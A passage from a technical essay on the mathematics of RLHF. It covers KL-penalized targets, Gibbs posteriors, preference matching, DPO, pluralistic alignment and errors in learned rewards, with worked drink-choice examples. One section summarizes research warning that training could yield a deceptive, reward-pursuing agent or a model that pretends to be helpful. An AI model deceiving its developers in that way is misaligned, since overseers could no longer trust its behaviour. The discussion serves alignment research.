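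Rejection sampling is slow when the penalty is weak. At β = 1 the judge accepts 40% of samples, so each accepted response takes 2.5 draws on average. At β = 0.5 the acceptance rate is 21%, and at β = 0.1 it is barely above 10%, which is the reference model's probability of suggesting water. If the best response had a reference probability of one in a million, a very small β would require about a million draws per accepted response. RLHF does this work during training, so each later response takes one draw.

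Setting the upper limit too high only wastes samples, but setting it too low distorts the result. If the judge in the drinks example took ln 2 as the maximum, it would have to accept water with probability 2. Since it can do no more than accept every time, as it does for tea, the accepted samples would be 43% coffee, 43% tea and 14% water, which is the target for a reward capped at ln 2.

### Yes-or-no rewards and the filtered model

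When a checker gives reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the judge accepts every passing response and accepts each failing one with probability exp(−1/β), which is about 37% at β = 1 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on passing.

Dymetman proves that, of all distributions that always pass, the filtered model is the one closest to the reference model. Let A be the probability that the reference model passes. For any policy q that always passes,

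KL(q, π_ref) = KL(q, filtered model) − ln A

The last term is the same for every such policy, so the filtered model itself has the smallest divergence. His example has five possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The filtered model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its divergence from the reference model is 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first response also passes every time, but its divergence is 2.30 nats. Expected reward is 1 for both, so maximizing reward alone does not favor either. With any positive β, the filtered model has the higher J.

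The convergence theorem describes how the target approaches the filtered model as β falls to zero. The probability of each response converges to its probability under the filtered model, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, goes to zero. KL(filtered model, target) also goes to zero, a result that Dymetman believes to be new. However, KL(target, filtered model) is infinite at every positive β. The values for his five-response example are as follows.

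| β | Probability of passing under the target | Total variation distance | KL(filtered model, target) | KL(target, filtered model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.313 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.127 | Infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | Infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Infinite |
| Zero (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

exp(−1/β) is never zero, so the target always gives a little probability to responses that fail. The filtered model gives them none, so the last column stays infinite.

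The infinite column shows why developers who want the filtered model can't drop the penalty strength and train the policy to minimize KL(policy, filtered model). A standard language model gives every response some probability, including every failing one, so this divergence is infinite for all the policies they could train, and the objective can't distinguish between them. The opposite direction, KL(filtered model, policy), is finite and can serve as a training objective, but RLHF doesn't use it. RLHF with a positive β therefore always aims at a softened version of the filtered model.

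How soft the conditioning is at a given β depends on the checker and the reference model. If 1% of the reference model's samples pass, 2.7% of the target's samples pass at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Dymetman recommends choosing the pass rate first and calculating β from it. In this example, a 99% pass rate requires β ≈ 0.109.

### What the hypotheses are, and who observed the evidence

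In ordinary Bayesian inference, a hypothesis is a claim that could be false. Alongside his treatment of RLHF, Fan gives a standard case in which a model must infer its task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The hypotheses are the possible tasks, and the examples are evidence because each task makes some examples more likely than others. The posterior gives the probability of each task, and the model's best prediction averages over the tasks. Further examples might show that the most probable task was the wrong one.

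Nothing similar holds for the responses in RLHF. A target probability of 0.25 for water means that the model should suggest water 25% of the time, not that some claim about water is 25% likely to be true. No later observation could show that water was a false hypothesis.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) instead puts the prior on the policy's weights, which is closer to what Bayesian statisticians do with other models. Bayes' rule still doesn't apply directly, because the data come from the policy's own behaviour and the paper can define their likelihood for only one setting of the weights. It therefore uses a reward-based likelihood from the control-as-inference tradition and calls the result a generalized or "Gibbs" posterior.

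A further difficulty is that developers assume the evidence, O = 1, and nobody observes it. Levine points out that one can drop the optimality variable, treat exp(r) as an unnormalized weight and get identical results. The event O = 1 also doesn't correspond to anything the labelers did. In the drinks example, the acceptance rate of 1/2 for tea equals the odds that a labeler prefers tea to water, which are one to two, but the probability of that choice is 1/3. Suppose we conditioned instead on a real event, in which a labeler sees the model's suggestion next to a glass of water and picks the suggestion. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens with probability 1/5 for coffee, 1/3 for tea and 1/2 for water, since a choice between two glasses of water is a coin toss. The posterior would be 44% coffee, 37% tea and 19% water, which is not the target that RLHF has at β = 1.

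Halving the penalty strength β squares the factor exp(r/β), which is the same as counting the evidence twice. At β = 0.5 the drinks have acceptance rates of 1/16, 1/4 and 1, as if two independent judges had to approve each one. Counting the same survey twice would be a mistake in statistics, but RLHF developers tune β, which sets how many times the evidence is counted.

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) shows that if the optimum is literally a Bayesian conditional under a single joint distribution of responses and evidence, then the reward divided by β must equal the logarithm of the posterior probability over the prior probability, apart from terms that don't depend on the response. The joint distribution then fixes the reward, so developers can't choose it independently. The note distinguishes this case from the many constructions that are only "posterior-like".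 The randomized judge satisfies the condition for any bounded reward, but only because we built the judge to fit the reward. To condition literally on an event in the world, we would have to start with the event, measure its probabilities, and derive the reward from them.

For these reasons, Fan's name for π*, a "Gibbs posterior", is more accurate. It means the result of a generalized Bayesian update in which exp(r/β) is a "pseudo-likelihood". The name keeps the arithmetic of Bayes' rule without implying that anyone collected data about which response is true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same distinction when it calls control-as-inference "computation, not statistical inference". The practical side of Korbak and colleagues' proposal still holds, because separating the target from the method and sampling instead of training require only the formula.

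### When luck enters the history

In the example of the tool that works one time in a hundred, reweighting whole transcripts by exp(r/β) led to a different policy from maximizing J. Bayesian conditioning has the same fault, and a simple gamble shows its size. Suppose an agent can choose a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The reference model picks each option half the time, and β is 1. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so moving away from the reference model adds a penalty without increasing expected reward. The policy that maximizes J therefore gambles half the time.

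Bayesian conditioning applies to whole histories, and here there are three of them:

- the sure reward, with reference probability 0.5 and weight exp(1)
- a lost gamble, with reference probability 0.25 and weight exp(0)
- a won gamble, with reference probability 0.25 and weight exp(2)

After normalization, their posterior probabilities are 0.393, 0.072 and 0.534. The posterior probability of gambling is therefore 0.607, and 88% of those gambles win, although the true odds are even. An agent that gambled with probability 0.607 would still win only half its gambles, so its expected reward would stay at 1 and it would incur a penalty of 0.023 for changing its behaviour. Even if the sure reward rose to 1.4, the posterior probability of gambling would be 51%, compared with only 40% at the optimum of J.

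Levine attributes the mismatch to the fact that exact inference conditions on the history being optimal, which tells us about the agent's luck as well as its choices. A policy taken from this posterior therefore acts as if the agent had some control over its luck, and he warns that the results can be disastrous.

His remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values, which is a case of structured variational inference. The evidence lower bound becomes J/β again, but it can no longer reach the log evidence. In the gambling example, ln Z over histories is 1.240 and the highest achievable J is 1. The gap of 0.240 is the divergence between the posterior and the closest behaviour the agent can produce.

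The mismatch affects agents but not RLHF on single responses, where the policy makes every random choice itself. Hwang and colleagues fold the environment's randomness into the reference policy, which makes their target the posterior over histories. Their method can benefit from lucky outcomes because it runs many attempts in copies of a digital environment and keeps the lucky ones. It couldn't do this with an action that happens only once, such as a payment.

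### Conditioning a predictive model

Some AI safety researchers wanted the conditioning to be literal because they thought it would be safer. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model trained only to predict text as a predictive model of the world that produced the text. Prompting the model then conditions it, so that it predicts what would follow in a world where the prompt existed. They hoped to get useful work from powerful models this way, for example by asking for the results human researchers would reach on a hard problem. They considered this the safest known route to slightly superhuman ability.

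A prompt can only condition a model on a specific text having appeared. Reinforcement learning could condition it on the appearance of some text that meets given criteria, with the reward as the acceptance test. Under what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the original distribution, not an agent that pursues reward.

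The difference matters to them because the two would need different safety measures. With a predictive model, the developers can choose a condition they consider safe, such as human authorship. An agent trained to get reward might keep pursuing its objective under any condition, and might deceive the developers about it. They worry that training could produce such an agent by reusing the machinery a language model already has for predicting people with goals. Training might also produce one because a simple goal-directed agent is simpler to specify than the right condition.

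Hubinger and colleagues write that, if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the conditioning hypothesis true, with β setting the size of the update. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They add that the formal result doesn't cover the common practice of stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty, though they suspect the difference is small. The result also concerns only the probabilities of responses, not how a network computes them, so a predictor and a deceptive agent that gave the same responses with the same probabilities would have the same J.

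Even if the hypothesis holds, it is unclear which conditional distribution the developers get. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training for helpfulness. The model might end up predicting a very helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or a helpful text, and all three would earn the same reward. The researchers consider the first two dangerous, because a model that predicts what an AI would write may predict what an unsafe AI would write.

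Bayes' rule shows why the reward can't settle this. Suppose the reference model's text is a mixture from three kinds of author: sincere helpers (30%), pretenders (10%) and indifferent authors (60%). The randomized judge accepts 80% of what the first two write and 20% of what the third writes. Among accepted texts, the shares are then 55%, 18% and 27%. Training has made indifferent authors rarer and nearly doubled the probability of a pretender, but sincere helpers still outnumber pretenders by exactly three to one. Here the update does concern hypotheses about the world, namely who wrote the text, but it can't change the relative odds of two hypotheses that lead to equally well-rewarded responses.

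The formula also treats each prompt separately, since π*(y | x) depends only on the reference model and the reward for that prompt. If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the target is the reference model unchanged. But a predictor that had concluded from other prompts that the author was helpful would change its answer to this one too. The objective doesn't constrain the policy on prompts that never appear in training, so the behaviour there depends on how the network generalizes.

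Some rewards make the condition easier to identify. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a camera image gets a reward of 1 if it shows a cat and 0 otherwise, so maximizing the reward amounts to conditioning on a cat. The condition is less clear when the reward is for images that people find beautiful. That reward could lead the model to predict a more beautiful world, to learn one rater's taste, or to imitate someone who wants that rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that a response has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, the acceptance rate would then be the human estimate, and the optimality event would be the property they judged. Where this isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, because the gap between the highest and lowest reward, divided by β, limits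 how far the update can shift the odds between any two responses.

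## Human preferences as the thing to match

RLHF starts from people's choices between responses, so one way to judge it is to compare the trained model's answers with those choices. If 70% of labelers prefer tea to coffee, one might expect the model to suggest tea 70% of the time when it recommends one of the two. Xiao and colleagues defend this standard for questions of opinion or taste. They give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The best decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a chain that learns only which dish is more popular can't tell how large the minority is.

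They call a policy preference matching when it follows the choice distribution, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). In the drinks example, π* at β = 1 is not preference matching, because it suggests coffee and tea equally often although labelers choose tea over coffee two times in three. The rewards are exact, so the mismatch isn't due to a bad reward model.

### Why the penalty has to be entropy

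Xiao and colleagues work out which penalties would make the choice distribution optimal. Let the policy maximize the average of r + R(p), where p is the probability that it gives the response and R is an unknown function. They assume that the network can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. For a prompt with k possible responses, the objective is then the sum of pᵢ · [rᵢ + R(pᵢ)]. A Lagrange multiplier λ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

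rᵢ + R(pᵢ) + pᵢ R′(pᵢ) + λ = 0

For a preference-matching policy, rᵢ = ln pᵢ + c, where c is the same for every response. Substituting this gives

R(p) + p R′(p) = −ln p + constant

This has to hold for every p between 0 and 1, because a suitable set of rewards can produce any such value. The left side is the derivative of p · R(p), so integrating and then dividing by p gives

R(p) = −ln p + C₁ + C₂/p

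The two constants don't affect which policy scores highest, because C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score and C₂/p, averaged over the policy's responses, always equals k · C₂. The remaining term, −ln p, averages to the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The preference-matching objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. In the drinks example, the choice distribution has an expected reward of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.96, which add up to 1.95, or ln 7, the highest value possible.

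Xiao and colleagues then let R depend on the response as well. C₂ may now vary between responses, but C₁ still can't. The standard penalty at β = 1 corresponds to −ln p + ln π_ref(y | x). Because the second term varies between responses, the penalty fails the test unless the reference model gives every response the same probability. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence (the family KL belongs to) doesn't remove the dependence on the reference model.

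### Preference collapse

With two possible responses and β = 1, the odds between them under π* are the labelers' odds times the reference model's odds. Suppose labelers prefer tea to coffee by 70 to 30, and the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. Tea then has weight 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.07 and coffee has weight 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27, so π* suggests tea 21% of the time. If the reference model never suggests tea, π* never does either, whatever the labelers prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

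To see how common this is, they generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. With both of the openly available language models they used, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response very often had nearly all the probability. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even.

They suspect that length partly explains this. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 100-token response is 2⁵⁰ times less probable than a 50-token one. A lopsided ratio between two texts therefore reflects their length and wording as well as any opinion they express, so this measurement is weak evidence that RLHF suppresses minority views. It does show that matching preferences between whole texts would require very large changes to the reference model.

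### What happened in training

The first attempt to train on reward plus entropy produced bad text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens it writes. Text with a perplexity of 7 is about as unpredictable as a series of uniform choices among seven tokens. Standard RLHF gave OPT-1.3B a perplexity of about 7, and preference matching gave it 2,343.56. For Llama-2-7B the values were 5.48 and 7.15, but one response from the model trained with preference matching was just the word "thank" repeated many times.

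This can happen because there are so many possible texts. OPT's vocabulary is about the size of GPT-2's, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose a million are sensible, and that every sensible string has the same reward and every gibberish string the same lower one. The gap between the two rewards would have to exceed 94 before the choice distribution gave sensible text even half the probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 94 means odds of about 10⁴¹ to one, which no set of human comparisons could establish. In standard RLHF the reference model keeps gibberish rare, but the entropy objective has no reference model.

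Xiao and colleagues' repair restores the ordinary KL penalty, with β = 1, where the reference model's probability is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the policy gets the entropy term. They prove that, among responses above the threshold, the optimal policy still matches the reward model's preferences. If the threshold applied to whole responses, a value of 0.3 would admit at most three per prompt, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The code presumably applies it to each token instead. The guarantee would then cover only responses in which every token is above the threshold, and probably few responses of 200 tokens or more meet that condition.

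The researchers trained both models on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and calculated the probabilities with which the policy and the reward model would each choose one response over the other. The preference-matching divergence is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over prompts.

| Model and method | Preference-matching divergence | Perplexity | Entropy | Length (tokens) |
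|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, repaired matching, threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 229 |
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF, β = 1 | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, repaired matching, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |

The improvements of 41% and 29% come from different values of β. At β = 0.1, the best threshold for Llama-2-7B lowered the divergence by only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33. The repaired method still beat standard RLHF in all 18 combinations of model, β and threshold that Xiao and colleagues tried.

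Even the improved values are far from a match. A policy that put all its probability on one of two responses the reward model scored equally would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, about the same as the best average for OPT-1.3B. Puzzlingly, the method rewards entropy, but every repaired run ended with lower entropy than the corresponding standard run. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses to which the reference model already gives high probability. The outputs were also about twice as long. Because the experiments measured the match against the reward model, they don't show whether people would find their own preferences better represented.

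Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, ran a similar comparison on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on reward plus entropy, dividing the entropy term by response length so that the policy couldn't raise it just by writing more. At the learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all three models over-optimized: the learned reward kept rising while the summaries lost more comparisons. Slower training stabilized the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models, but the 1-billion model did just as well with the entropy weight set to zero, so entropy wasn't what stabilized it. The 2.8-billion model never beat its starting point. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes may be noise. Still, both research groups had trouble once they removed the reference model.

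### The same rule on a different menu

The target distribution also describes human choice if the options people choose from are sampled from the reference model. Under Luce's rule, the many-option version of Bradley-Terry, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(r). If a person chooses among n draws from the reference model, the probability of picking a particular draw is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all n draws.

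When n is large, a fraction π_ref(y) of the draws are copies of y. Adding up the chances of picking any one of those copies, and dividing the numerator and denominator by n, gives

P(the pick is y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / [sum over y′ of π_ref(y′) · exp(r(y′))]

This is π* at β = 1. The choice distribution describes the same person choosing from a menu that lists every possible response once.

With two draws, the drinks example gives coffee 50.4%, tea 35% and water 14.6%. RLHF developers would expect the same shares among the winning responses in their data if both responses in each comparison came from the reference model. As the number of draws grows, the shares approach 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) turns the derivation into a way to generate text without training. The method draws n responses, scores them, and picks one with probability proportional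 to exp(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β. The paper proves that the KL divergence between π* and the resulting distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the drinks at λ = 1, its bound is about 0.03 nats with ten draws.

Each menu has a weakness. The reference model's menu contains six coffees for every water, and nobody asked the labelers whether that selection was fair. A reference model trained on web text also reproduces the patterns of that text. People may not follow Luce's rule when a menu repeats an item, since someone who sees sixty identical coffees is probably no more likely to want coffee than someone who sees one.

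If the menu contains every possible response, the choice distribution depends on how we count responses. Suppose coffee comes in three wordings that labelers like equally, and the reference model divides its 0.6 probability for coffee among them. Coffee's total probability under π* stays at 37.5%, because the three reference probabilities still add up to 0.6. Under the choice distribution, it rises from 1/7 to 3/9, because each wording now counts as a separate option. In open-ended text, the choice distribution therefore gives an opinion more probability simply because it can be phrased in many ways.

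The choice distribution is therefore a sensible standard when the list of options is fixed and short, as in a multiple-choice survey. For open-ended text, it needs a way to group texts that give the same answer, and Xiao and colleagues' definition doesn't include one. The target distribution doesn't have this problem, but its proportions depend partly on a model that wasn't trained to represent opinion.

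### When β is not 1

Developers usually set β well below 1, and then neither menu describes the result. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a fraction p of people prefer one of two responses, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times the 1/β power of its share of the preferences. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the shares are raised to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the probability that the target distribution gives the majority's response when the reference model produces both equally often.

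| Split among people | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

These figures assume unscaled Bradley-Terry rewards. If developers rescaled the rewards from a standard deviation of 3 to 1, β = 0.1 would raise the labelers' odds to the power 3.3, not 10. Xiao and colleagues' entropy term also depends on the scale, since its weight of 1 is correct only for unscaled rewards.

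Slocum and colleagues propose to control sharpening separately from the pull of the reference model. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities: the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely, and the policy's own entropy. Standard RLHF multiplies both by β. Their objective gives the entropy its own weight, α, and its optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

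Setting α = 1 leaves the labelers' odds unsharpened, and a small β still steers the policy away from text that the reference model would never write. In the drinks example, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give coffee 16%, tea 30% and water 54%, close to the choice distribution's 14%, 29% and 57%. When Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with their method, it worked best with α between β and 1, and text quality fell at larger values of α.

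### Fitting the policy to the comparisons

The formula for π* also allows developers to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels. Z is the quantity that nobody can compute, which makes the cancellation useful. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two language models. For a pair in which a person chose y₁ over y₂, the training loss is

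−ln σ(β · ln [π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · ln [π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap in reward into a probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss over a fixed set of comparisons. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the current policy predicts badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model degenerate.

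In the drinks example, π* at β = 1 gives coffee 0.375/0.6 = 0.625 times its reference probability, tea 0.375/0.3 = 1.25 times and water 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 times. Tea's ratio is twice coffee's and water's is twice tea's, matching the labelers' two-to-one odds. So although the policy suggests coffee and tea equally often, anyone who also has the reference model can recover the labelers' preference for tea. On this view, π* expresses human preferences as changes from the reference model.

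Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy encodes an equivalent reward. If the policy can represent any distribution, then with the reference model and β fixed, the reward (up to a constant for each prompt) and the policy carry the same information. So RLHF doesn't need a separate reward, and DPO can be described as a maximum-likelihood fit to human choices. But DPO still sharpens human preferences with β = 0.1, aiming at the policy that raises the labelers' odds to the tenth power, because β relates the policy to the predicted choices.

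In its developers' own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF with a reward model at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short dialogues. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies that found it weaker. The results may differ because real networks can't represent every distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this limitation can make DPO reverse people's preferences, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

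Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β = 10, fitting that pair exactly requires θ = 0.1. The probabilities become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Maximizing J with the true rewards would instead move θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 2.02.

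In such cases, a separate reward model can store preferences that the policy cannot represent. It can also score new responses as the policy writes them, while DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the DPO loss to move its solution closer to that of RLHF, and report better agreement with held-out human preferences.

Without the reference model, the inversion gives r = ln π plus a constant, so the fitted policy is the choice distribution. Çağatan and Akgün use this to explain SimPO, a successful variant of DPO that has no reference model but adds a length correction and a fixed margin between chosen and rejected responses. They suggest that training on a fixed dataset helps SimPO avoid the instability they saw when the policy generated its own training text.

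### What a single score averages away

So far a "perfect" reward model has meant one that reproduces the labelers' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. If labelers want different things, a single set of scores may not be able to do that. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the labeler's identity and, when some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, which of the two a labeler was judging.

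They prove that with unlimited data, and every pair compared equally often, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If we set A's fitted score to 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's about −1.24. The best-fitting reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a general property of RLHF, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

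The example also shows that a policy can match the reward model exactly and still be far from what people would choose. The choice distribution for these scores gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%. If the labelers could pick from all three, 60% would pick A, 40% would pick B and nobody would pick C.

Labelers could exploit a Borda count, as voters can. If the 60% falsely reported the order A, C, B, the Borda counts would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and their favorite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives labelers a reason to misreport.

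Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers, who prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit by spending time on the information, and the others gain 20 units each. The average benefit is 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out. If the others gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. However, if the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every response, Bradley-Terry fitting usually gets the order right.

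They propose estimating a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. When their models were trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, the responses themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on each half separately. A developer could therefore detect the mixture without labels for the two kinds of judgment. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the test prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring responses by the low end of their spread cut this to 13.4%, with little change in accuracy on helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2%).

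### Reproducing a split or settling it

Suppose labelers split 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues would have the model reproduce the split when the question is a matter of taste. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't assert a misconception half the time just because half of all people believe it. Both seem right for their own examples, but the comparison data may look the same in each. A 51 to 49 split yields a reward gap of 0.04 whether people differ in taste or half of them are mistaken. A policy that depends only on the reward, the reference model and β can't treat the two cases differently unless the reference model happens to.

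Favoring the majority answer is easiest to justify when raters disagree because of random error. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their training dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise. If 60% of labelers identify the better of two answers and the rest choose the other by mistake, a policy that reproduces the split is wrong 40% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the KL-regularized policy gives the better answer 98% of the time, much as a large majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues suggest that label noise is one reason their method got worse as it approached proportional representation.

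However, noise doesn't justify sharpening every split. Slocum and colleagues also consider a survey question about how best to reduce income inequality, where 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose each of four policies. A model that picks the first policy 99% of the time would give a misleading picture of public opinion. They similarly argue that RLHF would pick one of two equally good synonyms nearly every time. This is true of a near tie, where β = 0.01 turns 51% into 98%, but in an exact tie the target keeps the reference model's ratio.

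A model can also represent opinions without sampling them in proportion. Each user usually sees one answer, so a model that matched the survey would give one user in ten the least popular policy, with no sign that most people disagree. A single answer that described all four policies and the support for each would give every user more information. Researchers call the aim of serving diverse views pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines its distributional form with the example of a model that generates an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of a population holds it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adopts this form but grants that others may be equally valuable.

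Several recent projects try to match the spread of opinion without reducing it to one score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions, each with its own policy, whose disagreements match those in the comparison data. In the example with A, B and C, a function that ranks A first with weight 0.6 and one that ranks B first with weight 0.4 would reproduce every comparison exactly. The paper proves that the number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error allowed. Another approach replaces the reward with a game between policies, in which the payoff depends on how often people prefer one policy's response to the other's. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth payoff makes the result match preferences exactly.

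Other researchers measure opinions directly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* trains on data that record the distribution of human values for every question. It contrasts this with an earlier method that used separate language models to stand in for different communities and had to assume that each one represented its community well. Surveys don't exist for every question a user might ask, so *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates the distribution when the question arrives. It obtains a distribution of answers from each of several perspectives and combines them within and across demographic groups, without training on opinion data. The paper tests this method on four openly available models using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with recorded answers.

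## What the target becomes when the learned reward is wrong

If the aim of RLHF is to satisfy human preferences, the learned reward is only a proxy for the true one. A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons misjudges some responses, so training aims at the wrong target.

### How an error enters the target

Let the learned reward of a response be its true reward plus an error e(y). Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the target for the learned reward is the target for the true reward, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the error:

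target for learned reward = (target for true reward) · exp(e(y)/β) / C

The constant C is the average of exp(e/β) under the true target. An error that is the same for every response cancels out. Otherwise, the effect of an error depends on the penalty strength β. If one response is overrated by 0.5 and another is scored correctly, the odds between them are wrong by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

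In the drinks example, suppose the reward model overrates coffee by ln 3. At β = 1, the true target is 0.375 coffee, 0.375 tea and 0.25 water. The error multiplies coffee's weight by 3, and dividing all three weights by their new sum, 1.75, gives a learned target of 0.643 coffee, 0.214 tea and 0.143 water. The expected learned reward rises from 1.006 under the reference model to 1.053 under the learned target. The expected true reward stays exactly the same, at 0.347, because the gain from suggesting water more often than the reference model does cancels the loss from suggesting tea less often.

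Under the true reward, the identity for J shows that the target for the learned reward falls short of the maximum J by β times KL(target for learned reward, target for true reward). Here that shortfall is 0.147, which lowers J from its maximum of 0.470 to 0.323. The untrained reference model scores 0.347, so perfectly optimizing the learned reward would give a worse result than not training at all.

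Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use this formula (with β standing for the inverse of the penalty strength) and derive a second expression for the same loss. Let the reward change gradually from the learned one to the true one, and let π_t be the target when a fraction t of the error has gone. Then

loss = (1/β) · ∫ (1 − t) · Var_t(e) dt, for t from 0 to 1

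where Var_t(e) is the variance of the original error under π_t. In the drinks example this variance stays between 0.277 and 0.302 all the way, and the integral is again 0.147. The variance under the reference model doesn't appear, except in so far as the targets resemble it. A reward model can therefore pass every test on typical responses and still be dangerous to optimize.

### A rare mistake

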